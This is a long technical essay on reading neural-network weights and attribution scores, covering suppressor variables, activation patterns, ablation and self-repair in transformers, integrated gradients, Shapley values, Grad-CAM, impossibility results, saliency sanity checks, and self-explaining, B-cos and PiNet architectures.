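In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to convert the weights of a linear model into what they called an activation pattern. For a single score, the pattern is

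a = Cov(h) × w / Var(score),

where Cov(h) is the table of variances and covariances of the units. It gives the average change in each unit's activation that goes with a rise of one in the score. In the example, h1 has a variance of 5, h2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The pattern for h1 is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1, and for h2 it is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. The variance of the score is 1, so the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), and the suppressor drops out.

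Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general case for Gaussian noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. One input contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation s1, the other contains only noise with standard deviation s2, and the two noises have correlation c. The best possible linear classifier gives the second input −c × s1/s2 times the weight of the first. With c = 0.9, s1 = 2 and s2 = 0.5, the uninformative input's weight is 3.6 times as large as the informative one's, so it would rank first by size.

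The pattern always gives the second input zero, but deleting that input raises the expected squared error whenever the two noises are correlated. Shuffling its values among the examples, another common test of importance, raises the error by exactly twice as much as deleting it.

### Weight and pattern answer different questions

The weight and the pattern are both valid, but they measure different things. The weight is how much the score changes when h2 rises by one and h1 stays fixed. The pattern is how h2 varies with the score across the data. The network does use h2, and understanding how it reaches its answer requires the weight, while the pattern is needed to learn about ski resorts.

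The pattern can go wrong in the opposite direction. If a third unit is a perfect copy of the class, h3 = z, but has a readout weight of zero, it has no effect on the score. Its pattern is still 1 because it rises and falls with the score, so the pattern is false as an account of the network's computation.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence a model from features statistically related to the target, and argue that only the latter should count as important. In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a large weight on sex could wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

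I think they are right about the clinician but too strict about the word "important". An engineer who deleted the sex variable because it was unrelated to the disease would make the diagnosis worse.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues apply the argument to hiring in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). A non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may remove that attribute's influence from other variables, leaving the output independent of it. Likewise, in the glare example, weights (1, −1) give the score z, which glare does not affect. Weights (1, 0) give the score z + n, and glare makes the network decide half the cases wrongly even though the glare unit has no weight.

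They direct the criticism at models that people regard as readable by design, including linear models and those with few non-zero weights. They acknowledge that a short list of units is easier to check, but any unit on it may still be a suppressor. Identifying a suppressor requires the activations as well as the weights. If h1 detected snow and h2 detected leaves, and the two were unrelated, the same weights (1, −1) would mean that snow counts for ski resort and leaves count against it.

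Brain researchers already make this correction. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic signals from 28 people's brains as they chose between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and trained linear classifiers on the signals. They converted the weights into patterns before asking which regions were involved, because a classifier can give weight to places with no relevant signal if doing so cancels noise. They also dropped the signs of the patterns, which can depend on how the classes are labelled and on correlations between sources.

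The NeuroView papers interpret the raw weights, which leaves two possible explanations for the negative weights on the early steps in Chinatown. The weights could subtract what those steps leave behind in later hidden states, much as h2 subtracts glare. Or the early hours could be informative in themselves, which the separate analysis of weekend crowds around midnight supports. The covariance between each hidden state and the score would help decide between these explanations, and anyone with the trained network could compute it in minutes.

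Covariance, however, detects only straight-line relationships. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider a class that depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Neither signal alone predicts the class, so each has zero covariance with it, and a pattern computed over all the data would miss both. Their method instead approximates the model by a linear one near a single input and computes the pattern from similar examples. In their simulation, it gave the suppressor a score near zero and kept the two signals.

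### Units that share or trade weight

Correlation between units can also produce duplicates, which are probably more common than suppressors in wide networks. If h1 and h2 both equal z, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same score on every input, but the effect of removing one unit depends on how the weight is divided between them.

| Weights | Accuracy without h1 | Accuracy without h2 |
|---|---|---|
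| (1, 0) | 50% (score always zero) | 100% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 100% |
| (3, −2) | 0% | 100% |

These three networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, and the pattern is (1, 1) in all three. In the first, h1 looks essential. In the second, neither unit does. In the third, h2 has a large negative weight even though it detects the class perfectly.

Weight decay gives (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of squares. That is a sensible convention, but it ranks a unit lower when the unit has duplicates. Ten identical snow units would get a weight of 0.1 each and rank below a single texture unit with 0.5, though together the snow units add twice as much. Adding up weights by concept, as NeuroView does, helps if the duplicates have the same label. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, the usual way to get a short list of units, is the same however exact duplicates divide the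 weight, as long as no weight is negative. Tiny differences in the data then determine which unit is on the list.

Weight decay does not remove suppressors. In the glare example, fitting the weights by squared error with a penalty equal to the sum of their squares changes them from (1, −1) to about (0.36, −0.29). The classifier still gets every case right, and the glare unit's weight is still nearly as large in magnitude as the informative unit's.

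### Direct and total effects

So far each unit has affected the score only through its own readout weight, but a unit can also affect it by feeding another unit. Suppose h2 = ReLU(2 × h1) and the output is y = −h1 + h2. When h1 is 1, h2 is 2 and y is 1. Removing h1 also sets h2 to 0, so y falls from 1 to 0, even though h1 has a readout weight of −1 and so appears to lower the output.

The direct effect of h1 is −1, its effect through h2 is 2, and its total effect is 1. A unit's direct and indirect effects can reasonably have opposite signs. For example, if h1 detects white areas and h2 uses h1 to detect snow, a negative weight on h1 could correct for white walls.

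Whether the direct or the total effect is the right measure depends on its use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) holds that direct effects give the clearest picture of a component's role in a network's algorithm, and it blocks indirect routes when calculating one component's influence on another. That is reasonable for mapping how components connect. Predicting what will happen if a unit fails or an engineer edits it requires the total effect, which a readout weight doesn't supply.

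### Reading contributions off a transformer

Researchers have studied the gap between direct and total effects most closely in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between words, and MLP layers, made of hidden units, process one word at a time. Each of these components reads the stream and adds its output to it. At the end, a linear readout turns the stream into a score for every possible next word.

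Because the final stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can split the score into one term per component. This gives every component of an ordinary transformer something like the direct connection that NeuroView has to build in.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this method to find which components produce a model's choice between two labels. The difference between the labels' scores equals the sum of the components' contributions, divided by the overall size of the stream. The difference calculated this way matched the models' actual difference to within an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3, two open language models. (A nat is a difference of one between two logits.) In Qwen, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct effect and 46 for 80% of it. But the method attributes each part of the difference to the last component that wrote it, so it leaves out what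 a head contributes by supplying crucial information to a later head.

Dividing by the size of the stream can also credit a component that has no influence on the score, even though the contributions add up exactly to the score. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the readout takes the first number after dividing by the length. The score is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote (1.5, 2) gets credit for 1.5/5 = 0.3, or half of the score. Without that component, the stream is (1.5, 2), with a length of 2.5, and the score is still 0.6. The component only made the stream longer, and the division cancels that change. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, found that the part of the readout direction with no effect on the score for this reason made up 32% to 44% of the whole.

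### Compensation after ablation

When researchers remove a component from a language model, the score often falls by less than the component's direct contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they removed one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever word the model currently favours.

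Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by replacing the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was partial on average and varied widely from word to word. On some words, the score rose when they removed a helpful head.

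Some of this comes from the same division by the stream's size. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head shrinks the stream, so that everything left is, say, 2% larger after the division. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

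Another part comes from components that were already offsetting the one removed. In their example, an early component adds x to a score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also eliminates the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is what compensation generally is. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two units in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then shifted these units' activations in stages from the values for a true statement to those for a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the units. As the shift grows, a backup that switches on only when the main units fail should stay flat and then jump, while a component that always opposes the main units should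 change linearly.

They found that the responses followed straight lines. Of the 81 downstream units and directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 in the opposite direction to the main units and 16 in the same direction. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. Rescaling of the stream explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because deleting a signal shrinks the stream, while swapping it doesn't necessarily do so.

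This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair exists before anything is removed, but it comes from a single true-or-false task and from components chosen because their weights point to words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more mixed result in the language model Pythia-410M. Removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time, released almost all of the standing suppression but also increased the contributions of backup heads. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce that increase, so it must depend on other routes through the network.

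*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation occurs in an image network as well as in language models. The response of later layers does not come from the size of the disturbance alone, because disturbances as large as the ablation but unrelated to what the removed block had computed did not produce the same response.

Direct contributions are misleading even in an unmodified network if layers always counteract earlier ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers wrote to the stream over about 100,000 words and word fragments. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition developed during training and did not appear between layers further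 apart. If one layer adds 1.0 to a score and the next responds by subtracting 0.3, direct attribution reports a large positive contribution and a small negative one, although the second exists only because of the first.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which later components of a four-layer transformer removed about 90% of a head's output. The paper therefore pairs direct attribution with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input and runs the rest of the network again. A NeuroView network allows two equally simple tests, deleting a unit's term from the readout and, separately, deleting the unit itself. With y = −h1 + h2, deleting the h1 term raises the output from 1 to 2, while deleting unit h1 lowers it from 1 to 0.

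## Post-hoc attribution and when it agrees with the weights

In an ordinary network, the inputs and most hidden units have no readout weights. Post-hoc attribution methods score them using calculations on the trained network. When the scored units feed a linear readout, the best-known methods all return the contribution a reader could calculate from the weights. When units interact, the methods can disagree even about a network with two units.

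### Four attribution methods

Let f(x) be a class score for an input x, and let x′ be a baseline input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The slope of f with respect to one component of x is the rate at which f changes when only that component changes.

| Method | Score for input i |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | x(i) × slope of f in x(i), measured at x |
| Integrated gradients | (x(i) − x′(i)) × average slope of f in x(i) along the straight line from x′ to x |
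| Occlusion | f(x) minus the value of f when x′(i) replaces x(i) |
| Shapley value | Average change in f when x(i) replaces x′(i), over every order of switching the inputs from x′ to x |

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to explain why these methods multiply the slope by the input. In the example, capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better spent on the second. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second got $105,000 from the first and only $10,000 from the second. The slopes correspond to readout weights, and the slopes multiplied by the amounts invested correspond to contributions.

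A slope measured at a single point can miss an effect entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although x accounts for the whole rise. They designed integrated gradients to fix this by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

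Integrated gradients are also complete, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values are complete too, but they take far more computation. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, switching the pixels one by one takes 10,000 runs of the network for each order, while integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations in all. Switching pixels one by one also creates mixtures of photograph and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

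### Scores for hidden units

Any of these methods can score hidden units if one treats the activations in a layer as the inputs to the rest of the network. The baseline is then a list of activations, usually zeros or averages. Conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2018, keeps the baseline in the picture instead. As the picture changes in small steps from black to the real photograph, each step slightly changes a unit's activation. Conductance multiplies each change by the slope of the score in that activation and adds up the products:

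conductance of unit j = ∫ (∂f/∂h(j)) × (dh(j)/dα) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), unless some connections skip the layer, as NeuroView's do.

In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used Shapley values to divide a network's performance among its units. Trying every combination of units is impossible in a large network, so they sampled combinations and concentrated on the units that might still rank near the top. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, a large image network, destroyed its accuracy.

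Shapley values handle interactions differently from ablation, which removes one unit at a time. In the earlier example ReLU(P + Q − 1), with P and Q both 1, ablation gives each unit a score of 1. If the network computed the larger of P and Q instead, removing either one would not change the output, so ablation would give each a score of 0. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each unit in both cases. These values add up to the output, but they don't show whether both units are necessary or either one is enough.

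### Why the methods agree on a linear readout

Suppose the score is f = b + w(1)h(1) + w(2)h(2) + …, and the baseline activations are h′(1), h′(2) and so on. The slope of f in h(j) is w(j) everywhere. Averaging a constant slope changes nothing, so integrated gradients give unit j a score of

w(j) × (h(j) − h′(j)).

Replacing h(j) with its baseline h′(j) lowers f by w(j) × (h(j) − h′(j)), which is the occlusion score. This amount doesn't depend on which other units have already switched, so it is also the average over every order, which is the Shapley value. Conductance gives the same result because it multiplies the constant weight by the total change in activation. Gradient times input gives w(j) × h(j), which is the same formula with a baseline of zero, so the methods can differ only in the baseline.

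Ancona and colleagues proved that scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two related methods correctly predict the effect of zeroing every possible group of features only if the network is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, as in the ski resort network. Units C and D have activations of 1.5 and 0.5 on the snowy photograph, and their readout weights for ski resort are 2 and −1.

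| Baseline | Score for C | Score for D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activations | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A black picture | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| An entirely green picture | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

D's activation is 2.1 on the green picture and 1.6 lower on the snowy photograph, and a lower D raises the score for ski resort. D therefore counts against the class when the baseline is zero and in favour of it when the baseline is the green picture. Both results are correct, so readers can't interpret a published score without knowing its baseline.

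The agreement with the weights holds only for the readout step. In the earlier network y = −h1 + h2, a method that lets h2 respond to h1 measures h1's total effect, which is 1, while the readout weight on h1 is its direct effect, −1.

NeuroView's readout is also linear in the squashed values, not the raw activations. In the NeuroView version of the ski resort network, the sigmoid turns C's activation of 1.5 into 0.82. With a weight of 2, C contributes 0.64 relative to its resting value of 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients also give the raw activation a score of 0.64, but gradient times input gives it 0.45 because the sigmoid is flatter at 1.5 than it is between 0 and 1.5.

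When the methods agree with the weights, they have the same faults as the weights. They all give a large score to a suppressor such as the glare unit.

### How an interaction splits the methods

The product y = h1 × h2 equals 6 when h1 = 2 and h2 = 3. The derivative of y with respect to h1 is h2, so gradient times input gives h1 a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and h2 also gets 6. Setting either unit to zero lowers the output to 0, so occlusion also gives each unit a score of 6. With either method, the two scores total 12, twice the output.

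Integrated gradients from zero follow the path (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to h1 grows steadily from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so h1 gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to h2 averages 1, so h2 gets 3 × 1 = 3. For the Shapley value, whichever unit switches on second gets all 6, so averaging over the two orders again gives 3 each.

The interaction creates this disagreement. How much h1 is worth depends on the value of h2, so the answer depends on whether h2 is at its full value, at zero or somewhere on the way. If the output were a sum of separate curves, one for each unit, then occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give each unit the change in its own curve, however bent the curve was. (Gradient times input could still differ, as it did on the function that goes flat.)

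Zeroing h1 lowers the output by 6, and so does zeroing h2 or zeroing both. No pair of scores can predict all three results, because each score would have to be 6 and their total would also have to be 6.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe attribution methods as rules for dividing separate effects and joint effects. In their example, a network scores a picture as a study room with the formula 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present. With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion assigns the whole joint effect to every object involved, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so the book gets 3.67 and the others get 0.67 each, for a total of 5.

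Integrated gradients divide a joint effect in proportion to the exponents. The two units in h1 × h2 therefore get equal shares, but if one unit is squared, it gets twice the share of the other.

| Method | h1 × h2 at (2, 3) | h1² × h2 at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 6 and 6 | 24 and 12 |
| Occlusion to zero | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 and 3 | 8 and 4 |
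| Shapley values from zero | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each separate effect to its own input and divide each joint effect completely among the inputs that produce it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy these principles but can still disagree sharply, so the principles are not enough to choose between them. If the output is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

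In trained networks, how much the methods disagree depends on how strongly the features interact. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten digit in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's ranking had the larger effect at first, but integrated gradients' ranking did after about 20 pixels. This makes sense because occlusion measures one pixel at a time, while integrated gradients follow all the pixels as they change together. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method gave nearly the same scores because each word contributed almost independently. Agreement between occlusion and integrated gradients is therefore a quick sign that the features' effects mostly add up, whereas occlusion and gradient times input also agree when features are multiplied together.

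### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, reads its scores from the weights, but it requires a particular architecture. The network must average each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions in the picture and pass the averages straight to a linear readout. Since averaging and weighting can happen in either order, one can weight the channels at each position first:

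map(position) = w(1) × A(1, position) + w(2) × A(2, position) + …

Here w(k) is channel k's readout weight for the class, and A(k, position) is the channel's activation at that position. The average of the map over all positions equals the class score minus the readout's constant.

Suppose a picture has four positions. A snow channel has activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and a weight of 2, and a tree channel has activations of 0, 2, 2 and 0 and a weight of −1. Each channel averages 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Adding the weighted activations at each position gives a map of 8, −2, −2 and 0, which also averages 1. The map shows where the evidence for and against the class came from, but only in the last convolutional layer, where an activation at one position can depend on much of the picture.

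Many image networks, including VGG-16, have hidden layers between the last convolutional layer and the readout. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and retrained the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, works without retraining. It replaces each channel's readout weight with the slope of the class score with respect to that channel's activations, averaged over all positions, and sets negative values in the map to zero. In a network with the CAM architecture, this slope is the readout weight divided by the number of positions, so the Grad-CAM and CAM maps are the same apart from scale and the missing negative values.

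Grad-CAM was a large gain because it works on almost any convolutional network and explains the network actually in use. But its averaged slope has to be recalculated for each picture, unlike a readout weight, so it doesn't show how a channel counts in general. The map's average also no longer has to match the score.

Averaging the slopes can even remove an important channel from the map. Suppose a score is a channel's activation on the left of the picture minus its activation on the right, and these activations are 3 and 1. The channel determines the whole score of 2, but its slopes of 1 and −1 average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Setting negative values to zero also hides evidence against a class, such as the two values of −2 in the example above.

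### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a complete set of scores does not, in general, describe how the network will respond if an input changes.

An attribution score doesn't always show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5), a network with one input and two hidden units, both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. A complete attribution method's scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline, so it gives the single input a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g.

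The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a network is a sum of separate functions of each input, then each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near x with a function made of two straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. The baseline must also sometimes lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about.

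Under these conditions, for any behaviour near x and any score, some network has both. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a network's output rises or falls as a feature increases. If their method is right with probability at least 70% for every network whose output rises, it is right with probability at most 30% for some networks whose output falls, which is no better than guessing "rises" 70% of the time without looking at the network.

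This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that scores are misleading for any particular trained network. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does give the right answer for small enough changes. The scores from a complete method still add up to the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

The theorem also does not prevent anyone from changing the input and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a possible watermark of ten pixels, in a network whose output cannot change too steeply. They calculate that about 20,000 runs of the network would be enough to detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

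They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the attribution scores could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The image tests are less informative because they treated each pixel as a feature, and few people use attribution maps to predict the effect of a single pixel.

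The theorem does not apply to a linear readout. Anyone who knows the baseline can divide a unit's score by h(j) − h′(j) to recover its weight, which gives the response to any change in that activation when the others stay fixed. The sign of the score alone does not give the direction of that response. D scored 1.6 against the green picture, but raising D lowers the ski resort score. The theorem still applies to attribution scores for pixels, because the layers below the readout in a NeuroView network are as flexible as those of any other network.

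Ruling out interactions is not enough either. The functions f and g each have a single input, so they contain no interactions, yet their scores are identical. If a network is built from one-input functions, though, a reader can plot each function and see where it rises.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem persists even for curves of a known, simple shape, a × xⁿ − x, where only a is unknown and comes from a normal distribution. With n = 2, an input of 1 and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score has the wrong sign for about 31% of the curves. With the baseline fixed at 0.8, it has the wrong sign for about 2%. Someone who could read a from the weights would always get the sign right, whatever the baseline. A restricted architecture is useful mainly because it lets people read such coefficients, and it may do little to make attribution scores more reliable.

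### Randomization checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps for images, often called saliency maps, depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way back to the input, stayed largely the same when the upper layers were random. If a map outlines the same dog after the layers that choose between classes have become random, it cannot explain why the network chose "dog".

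Later work showed that the checks are harder to interpret than they seem. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had influenced the results, and found that some of the conclusions changed on simple tasks they designed. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that uninformative noise does very well on the check because it looks different every time. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact, and that channels with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly.

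In the CAM example, replacing the readout weights of 2 and −1 with random values of −1.5 and 0.5 changes the map from 8, −2, −2 and 0 to −6, 1, 1 and 0. Many published maps show only sizes, and without signs these two maps look much alike, even though each shows exactly how its network reached the score. Because a correct map can stay similar when the weights are randomized and a useless one can change, the check works better as a warning than as a way to rank methods.

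### A different linear map for each input

Between fixed readout weights and post-hoc scores lies a family of networks whose output is a linear function of the input, with coefficients that depend on the input:

y = W(x)x.

W(x) has a row for each class and a column for each input, so every class score is a sum of coefficients times inputs. Ordinary ReLU networks already have this form if one allows a constant. Once a photograph has determined which ReLUs are on, only multiplication and addition remain. On the snowy photograph, which is 0.7 white and 0.2 green, the small network computes

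ski resort = 5 × white − 2.5 × green − 0.5 = 2.5.

On a photograph that is 0.1 white and 0.8 green, different units are on, and the same network computes

ski resort = 1 × white − 2 × green − 0.1 = −1.6.

Both sums are exact, but white has a coefficient of 5 in one and 1 in the other. Someone who had seen only the snowy photograph could not have predicted the second formula. The explanation is therefore local, and making it global would give up the network's flexibility. Ji and colleagues observe that a model with the same coefficients for every input is generally a linear model.

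An exact sum also doesn't determine the coefficients. For example, the product h1 × h2 can have coefficients (h2, 0), (0, h1) or (h2/2, h1/2). When h1 = 2 and h2 = 3, the contributions are 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3, which all add up to 6. The architecture uses one of these versions, but there is no reason to prefer it based on input–output behaviour.

A coefficient is not the same as a slope, because changing the input also changes W(x). Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) point out in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the two are equal for ReLUs but not for smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. At z = −2, SiLU's coefficient is 0.12 and its slope is −0.09. Someone who treated the coefficient as a weight would expect an increase in z to raise the output, but it lowers it.

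### Self-explaining networks and B-cos networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to make such coefficients behave like the weights of a linear model. Their network computes

f(x) = θ(1)(x) × h(1)(x) + … + θ(k)(x) × h(k)(x),

where the h's are a small number of concepts, either chosen by hand or learned, and a separate network produces the coefficients θ. They acknowledge that this form alone is no more interpretable than any deep network. It is easy to see why. For any function F, one can set θ(1)(x) to F(x)/h(1)(x) wherever h(1) is not zero and set the other coefficients to zero. The formula then has the right shape, but the first coefficient conceals the entire computation.

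They therefore add a penalty to the training loss, equal to the size of

∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x),

where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the score in each input and J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts. If this is zero, then for a small change in the input the score moves as if the coefficients were constant.

The penalty is only a proxy for stable coefficients. If the concepts are the inputs themselves, a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs can have zero penalty everywhere except where the inputs are equal. But its coefficients jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the first input becomes larger than the second.

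The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. The network's explanations were much more stable than post-hoc ones. When the researchers added faint noise to a digit, an ordinary network's prediction changed by at most 0.0001, but several post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

An explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable but could still be unfaithful. To test faithfulness, they set one coefficient at a time to zero and compared the drop in probability with the relevance scores. This deletes a term from the final sum, so the class score drops by exactly that term by construction. A harder test would change the concept in the input and let the coefficients change too.

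B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, constrain the layers instead of adding a penalty. Each B-cos unit has a weight vector of length 1 and multiplies its weighted sum of inputs by |c|^(B − 1), where c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. For an input of (3, 4) and B = 2, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) give a weighted sum of 3, but the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8.

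A unit responds strongly only if its weights resemble its input. Training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the pictures, and multiplying the layers together gives a single matrix W(x) that tends to look like the object. Researchers later converted trained networks to this design by modifying the architecture and continuing the training.

Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that ordinary networks already contain similar patterns. They replaced the gradient with W(x) in four explanation procedures and tested each on three image networks, using five measures of quality. This improved the results in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in seven. The other seven were inconclusive.

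In ReLU networks, however, W(x) and the gradient are identical, so the improvement there had to come from something else. The researchers replaced each ReLU's on–off switch with a gradual one when calculating the explanation, and left the network's own computation unchanged. The resulting maps were cleaner and did better on most of the measures. But multiplying the input by the softened coefficients no longer gives the network's actual output, so the maps lose the exactness that made W(x) attractive.

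### PiNets and the charge of rationalization

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that a network doesn't necessarily use an explanation that is built into it. For example, a network could have two outputs that share the same hidden layers, one that names an animal and one that draws a map of it. Removing the map output wouldn't change the name. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such explanations "parallel rationalizations" and regard them as no better than post-hoc ones.

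They require an explanation to come before the prediction and to enter it through one simple step. Their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, compute

y = a + π(1)(x) × z(1) + π(2)(x) × z(2) + …

The z's are features readers already understand, such as pixel values, and a deep network produces the coefficients π. Because the sum is the last step, changing a coefficient changes the prediction.

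They also criticize the two earlier designs on these grounds. Self-explaining networks for images rely on learned concepts, whose meaning readers have to guess. Lobet and Chiaromonte add that if the concepts were clear, fixed coefficients could replace the varying ones. B-cos networks multiply by the input in the first layer, and the linear form appears only after one rewrites the formula.

The objection to learned concepts is strong, but the objection to B-cos networks seems weaker. A B-cos network's output is exactly W(x)x, so removing W(x) would change the prediction, while removing a separate attribution map would not.

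Their first experiment shows that their requirement is not sufficient. They trained networks to report whether generated pictures of squares, circles and triangles contained a triangle. One version of the PiNet had a poorly suited decoder, the part that turns hidden activations into a map of coefficients. This version classified accurately, but its maps looked random because the network had already computed the answer and merely passed it through the coefficients. A reader could learn nothing about triangles from the maps, even though they came before the prediction and determined it completely.

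With a better decoder, the maps did pick out the triangles, although the training labels did not include their locations. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each type and compared them with Grad-CAM, which they chose partly because it had passed the randomization checks. On the raw maps, PiNets with a suitable decoder tended to outperform Grad-CAM.

When the researchers turned each map into a yes-or-no mask, using the cut-off that worked best on the test pictures, the basic PiNet did slightly worse. Averaging ten PiNets removed this difference, as did training the network to give the same explanation when shown only the highlighted part of the picture. Supplying 25 correct outlines during training made the masks nearly perfect.

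These comparisons measure whether a map covers the triangle, not whether it describes the network's computation. If a network recognized triangles by their corners, a faithful map would mark only the corners and would score badly. The claim that the PiNet's maps are faithful is based on its formula, and the experiment tests whether those maps are also easy to read.

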